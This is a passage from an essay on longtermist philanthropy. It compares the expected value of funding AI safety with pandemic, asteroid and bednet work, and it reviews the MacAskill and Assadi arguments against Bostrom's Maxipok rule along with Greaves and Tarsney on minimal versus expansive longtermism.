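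Real studies are less reliable, and there may be little time for them if ASI is close. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a 2026 forum post, calls it strange that even learning more might not be justified, but acknowledges that new information can widen a range and that some people with imprecise credences would pay to avoid free information. DiGiovanni adds that a funder who later finds a clearly helpful project may still be unable to say that it is better than what they would otherwise have done. These complications are real, but they seem a weak reason to forgo a cheap study that could show that a billion-dollar programme does harm.

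A few years of data could show how quickly a country builds its own chips when it can't import them, or whether a safety method keeps working as systems become more capable. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where important new considerations have emerged at different rates, to see which methods work best when surprises are common. Such work could narrow the range for Δp. It would narrow the range for Vs − Vc much less, because researchers can't observe what a human or an AI civilisation would be worth in a million years.

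## Comparing risk reduction with other ways to do good

Even if a funder is convinced that the billion-dollar programme lowers the risk and has a very high expected value, the programme may not be the best use of the money. Most of the premises that make it look so valuable, such as a long future full of good lives, concern the future in general rather than AI, so they also raise the value of anything else that would protect or improve that future. If humanity has 10^24 descendants instead of 10^14, the programme is worth ten billion times as much, but so is work that makes an extinction-level pandemic less likely. The programme easily outperforms bednets because the comparison counts only the near-term benefits of bednets.

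### Other existential risks

Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many lives 100 dollars would save in expectation, depending on which risk it goes to and how many people the future would hold:

| Use of 100 dollars | 10^24 future lives (main estimate) | 10^18 (low) | 10^14 (restricted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted work on ASI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
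| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

By this calculation, work on ASI is about 5,000 times better than work on pandemics and over 3 million times better than the search for asteroids. These ratios don't depend on the number of future people, but the comparisons with nets do. With 10^14 future people, nets are slightly better than pandemic work and about 800 times better than asteroid work.

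The estimate of a trillion lives is very uncertain, because no data support the assumption that a billion dollars would remove a hundredth of the risk. If the money removed only a ten-thousandth, 100 dollars would save 10 billion lives, and ASI work would be 50 times better than pandemic work instead of 5,000 times. The pandemic figure is uncertain too. If protective equipment and monitoring for new pathogens could also achieve the same reduction for 2.5 billion dollars instead of 250 billion, pandemic work would save about twice as many lives per dollar as ASI work. Each of these changes is a factor of 100, and neither is outlandish.

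The ranking also depends on p, the probability of an AI catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about how likely a catastrophe is may make other causes, such as poverty and global health, relatively more attractive. Using the surveyed 5% makes those causes relatively less attractive.

ASI could also change the value of pandemic work. The estimate assumes that stronger health systems lower the risk for a hundred years. If safe ASI arrived after twenty years and could stop any pathogen, the spending would lower the risk for only a fifth of that time. But health systems also prevent ordinary epidemics, a benefit the table leaves out.

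A funder could also invest the money and spend it later. Greaves and MacAskill suggest a fund that invests its money until a good enough opportunity to help the far future appears. At a return of 5% a year, a billion dollars grows to 1.63 billion in ten years. If a dollar does as much good then as now, waiting is better only if the chance that ASI arrives in the meantime is below about 39%. Someone who expects ASI within the decade would therefore do more good by spending the money now.

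### Maxipok

Choosing among existential risks makes sense if reducing one of them is the best way to help the distant future. Bostrom's Maxipok rule implies that it is. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought.

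They agree that the far future matters enormously. But they object that people can also bring about trajectory changes, which are lasting changes in how good the future will be if no existential catastrophe occurs. For example, campaigners might win legal rights for digital minds before anyone creates such minds in large numbers, or persuade governments to put an expiry date on the first treaties about space.

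Let P be the probability that no existential catastrophe happens, and K the expected value of the future if none does, on a scale where a catastrophe is worth zero. The action is x, and b is a baseline in which someone simply wastes the money. The action is then worth Px × Kx − Pb × Kb, which splits into two parts:

**Overall impact = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)**

MacAskill and Assadi call the first part existential impact. It equals Δp × (Vs − Vc) when Vc is zero. The second part is trajectory impact, which the calculation for the billion-dollar programme omits because it assumes that the programme doesn't change Vs.

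Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future without this government is worth 100 points, provided humanity survives, the two parts are:

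- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 point
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5 points

The expected value of the future falls from 99 points to 95, a loss of about 4%. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because only the reduction in risk counts. With a 5% loss of value, the government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

We can use the same formula to work out what another project must achieve to match the billion-dollar programme. The programme's existential impact is 1 in 100,000 of the value of the surviving future. A project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making that future 1% better is worth almost exactly as much, whether the future holds 10^14 lives or 10^24. However, any estimate of that 1 in 1,000 chance would be at least as much of a guess as Δp.

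Some readers thought the paper attacked a stronger rule than Bostrom's. In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a summary that MacAskill and Assadi posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that Maxipok is a heuristic and so can't be false. The reader argued that it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, and that a single invented case tells us little about that. The reader added that showing that better actions exist doesn't help a funder find them. Fin Moorhouse, who also works at Forethought, largely agrees that Maxipok is a heuristic. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* from April 2026, he describes both Maxipok and Forethought's advice to aim for great futures as approximations to maximising expected value.

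### Whether the future is all or nothing

Maxipok would be a good approximation if, whatever we do, the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy. If it were true, we could change the odds of a good future, but we couldn't make a good future 5% worse. They consider three defences of Dichotomy and reject them all, though they don't think the matter is obvious.

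One defence is that any decent civilisation will drift towards the best one, so a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would end up achieving 90%. In the economic version of this argument, people get tired of spending on themselves, so once they are rich enough, even a weak wish to do good would determine how they used the rest of their money.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wishes have no limit. People might collect galaxies as a hobby, or compete endlessly to be the richest. Those who do spend on their ideals might have the wrong ones, and, for example, keep building temples to their favourite god. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being convinced.

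A reader answered that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than some particular thing they already believe in, should come to agree as they share information. Their futures would then look alike even if they were all mistaken. This seems plausible for such people, but someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows could share all their information and still disagree.

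Another defence is that value has a fairly low ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people who live in peace on an unspoilt Earth, or beyond it if they choose. Few of us would trade this utopia for a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that it is near the ceiling. But for this defence to work, the ceiling has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, and high enough that we are not close to it already.

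A limit on how good outcomes can be also doesn't limit how bad they can be, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Humanity could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. If a utopia around one star is near the limit, a hell that filled all of them could be about 10^22 times as bad as the utopia is good. A chance of more than 1 in 10^22 of such a hell would then make human survival bad in expectation, which would not support Maxipok. One reader doubted that vast numbers of people would ever have lives worse than death, because people could end such lives. But farm animals can't do this today, and digital workers might not be able to either.

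The third defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other likely use. Suppose some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of energy. A civilisation that fills space with it achieves an enormous amount, and any other civilisation achieves close to nothing by comparison. One survey provides a little evidence for this, as over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our sensations of light, sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, so pleasure may also grow more slowly as the stimulus increases. Most of us would probably also prefer ten years as good as our best moments to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, partly because we did not evolve for happiness and other minds might be capable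 of far more of it.

Even if the third defence is right about value, different groups may divide up the resources. If people who want the best possible use control 30% of the stars, the future achieves about 30% of the value it could, and a funder might be able to raise that share to 31%. MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone who thinks Dichotomy is as likely to be false as true should expect a good many futures of intermediate value, unless far more is at stake if it is true.

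The argument about division depends on the number of groups. One reader suggested that with a vast number, the differences between them would average out, so most futures would have a similar total value and surviving until the division would matter most. The arithmetic is right if the groups are independent. If each of a million groups has a 30% chance of using its territory well, the share that do will almost always be within about 0.1 percentage points of 30%. But that chance probably depends on which ideas are widespread when settlement begins, and changing those ideas would affect all the groups at once.

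The best reply to the paper may be a weaker form of Dichotomy, from the reader who called Maxipok a heuristic. On this view, most lasting changes that take us away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value of those futures. These changes would therefore count as existential catastrophes, and much of what MacAskill and Assadi recommend would count as reducing existential risk. The dispute is then partly about labels, since replacing a future worth 8 points with one worth 100 gains 92 points whatever we call it. The reply doesn't cover cases like the world government, where the loss is only 5%.

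### Whether other changes would last

Maxipok could also be right because the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values might all fade over thousands of years, while extinction is permanent. MacAskill and Assadi object that this argument would support work on asteroids and pandemics but not on alignment. If only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, we should maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives, and an ASI that took over and settled the stars would be such a civilisation. Anyone who values the billion-dollar programme for its effect on the distant future therefore has to believe that control over the future can last.

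MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and settling space could fix the distribution of power. They think a group holding a star system could plausibly defend it against a much richer attacker, because the distances are enormous and the defenders could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, the first division of the stars might never change. Earlier events could also lead to lock-in. A dictator who is secure for only ten years might use that time to gain another twenty, and advanced AI might arrive within those years and make the regime permanent.

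There are reasons to doubt this. An AI with fixed goals would still learn new facts, which could change what it did and perhaps even how it interpreted its goals. In the discussion of *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) raises the possibility that the earliest settlers could lose their advantage if faster ships overtook them. Hutchinson also reports a strong intuition that nobody can predictably affect anything over such long periods, but isn't sure how far to trust it, since ASI would make the world so different from the one in which the intuition formed. Another participant noted that if settling space makes later extinction unlikely, it might preserve ideas and institutions in the same way.

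### Survival or a better future

MacAskill replied to Hutchinson with some rough probabilities. He sees a less than 1% chance that something will happen by 2100 to stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, because he thinks that humans would survive most AI takeovers and that some other species might develop technology if we died out. He sees a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation. He says the figure for predictable changes is lower, but not by enough to alter the conclusion.

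We can't tell from these numbers alone which kind of work is better. If the 1% would mean losing all the value of the future, the events in the 50% have to change that value by 2% on average to matter as much, and "meaningfully" could mean less than that. Most of the value of the billion-dollar programme also belongs in the larger category, because MacAskill sees AI safety as a question of who will guide the future. His comparison mainly weakens the case for preventing extinction from causes other than AI.

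In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, MacAskill looks at how much better the future could be. Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that if it does, the future will achieve 10% of its potential value. The expected value of the future is then 9.5% of the maximum. Removing all the risk would raise this to 10%, while doubling the value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe would raise it to 19%.

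*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* takes this further. If the value of the future is the product of hundreds of factors, each between zero and one, the average future might achieve only 10^-20 of what is possible, and improving it could be astronomically more important than survival. But it doesn't follow that any particular project to improve the future does more good than one that makes survival more likely. Raising one factor by 1% raises the product by 1%, however small the other factors are, and the chance of survival is one more factor. A low product leaves a lot of room for improvement, but a billion dollars wouldn't necessarily improve it much.

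The same critic finds MacAskill's arguments for lasting effects surprisingly robust, but sees no evidence that we can predict whether those effects will be good. For example, early treaties about space might prevent better ones that ASI could have helped to write. Making people immortal might entrench tyrants or give everyone time to become wise. This unpredictability seems to be a more serious problem for trajectory changes than for safety work. We can't easily predict what a misaligned ASI would do with the universe either, but most people agree that they don't want one to take over, while they disagree about which values should last.

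That agreement also has a practical advantage. As another reader of *Against Maxipok* pointed out, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

One argument for working on trajectory changes is that they are more neglected. MacAskill estimates that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as work to stop people from using AI to seize extreme power. In a survey he ran at a summit on existential security in February 2026, participants ranked this kind of power grab as the top priority, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warns that they may not have been typical even of the attendees.

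In practice the two kinds of work overlap a good deal. An entrenched dictatorship counts as an ASI catastrophe, so a project that prevents one has existential impact even if its supporters describe it as improving the future. Moorhouse hopes that similar actions will help both to reach the best futures and to make ordinary ones somewhat better. His example is the concentration of power, which looks bad for both goals.

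MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", which they define as events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If a billion dollars spent on a grand challenge raised that value by 0.001%, a hundredth of the threshold, it would do as much good as the programme. Nobody has shown that the money could achieve this, but the evidence for the programme's own effect is hardly better.

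### How far the argument extends

If the next billion dollars for ASI safety would do an extraordinary amount of good, it is tempting to conclude that the world should spend trillions. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, explain why this doesn't follow. The usual argument for longtermism considers a few risks from new technology and estimates the value of spending a little more on them. They say that this supports only a minimal version of the view, while many of its supporters and critics have a much more expansive one in mind. The two differ in three ways:

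| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to improve the far future | Perhaps only direct work on a few technological risks | A very wide variety |
| Decisions where the far future matters most | Some made by philanthropists, policymakers and people choosing careers | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| Spending at which it stops being the best use of money | Possibly as little as 2% of world GDP | Not even at more than 50% of world GDP |

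A person can accept the expansive view in one row and the minimal view in another. MacAskill and Assadi, for example, argue for more ways to improve the far future, but this doesn't commit them to the claim that people should base everyday choices on it.

Greaves and Tarsney leave open which version of longtermism is true, but find the arguments for the expansive one more speculative. They think better education and forecasting would probably reduce existential risk indirectly, though it is hard to say by how much. They are unsure whether faster economic growth would raise or lower the risk. They also worry that hopeless projects gain some credibility from sharing the label "longtermist" with the few excellent ones.

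For a funder of ASI safety, the row about spending matters most, because an estimate for one billion dollars provides very little information about how quickly returns fall. Suppose the world has already spent 10 billion dollars on the problem, and the next billion would do 4,000 times as much good as nets, the figure for 10^14 future lives. That estimate is compatible with different rates of decline. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, it does more good in safety work than in nets until the total reaches 40 trillion dollars, about a third of what the world produces in a year. If the value is inversely proportional to the square of total spending, the two are equal at about 630 billion dollars, or roughly half a percent of a year's output.
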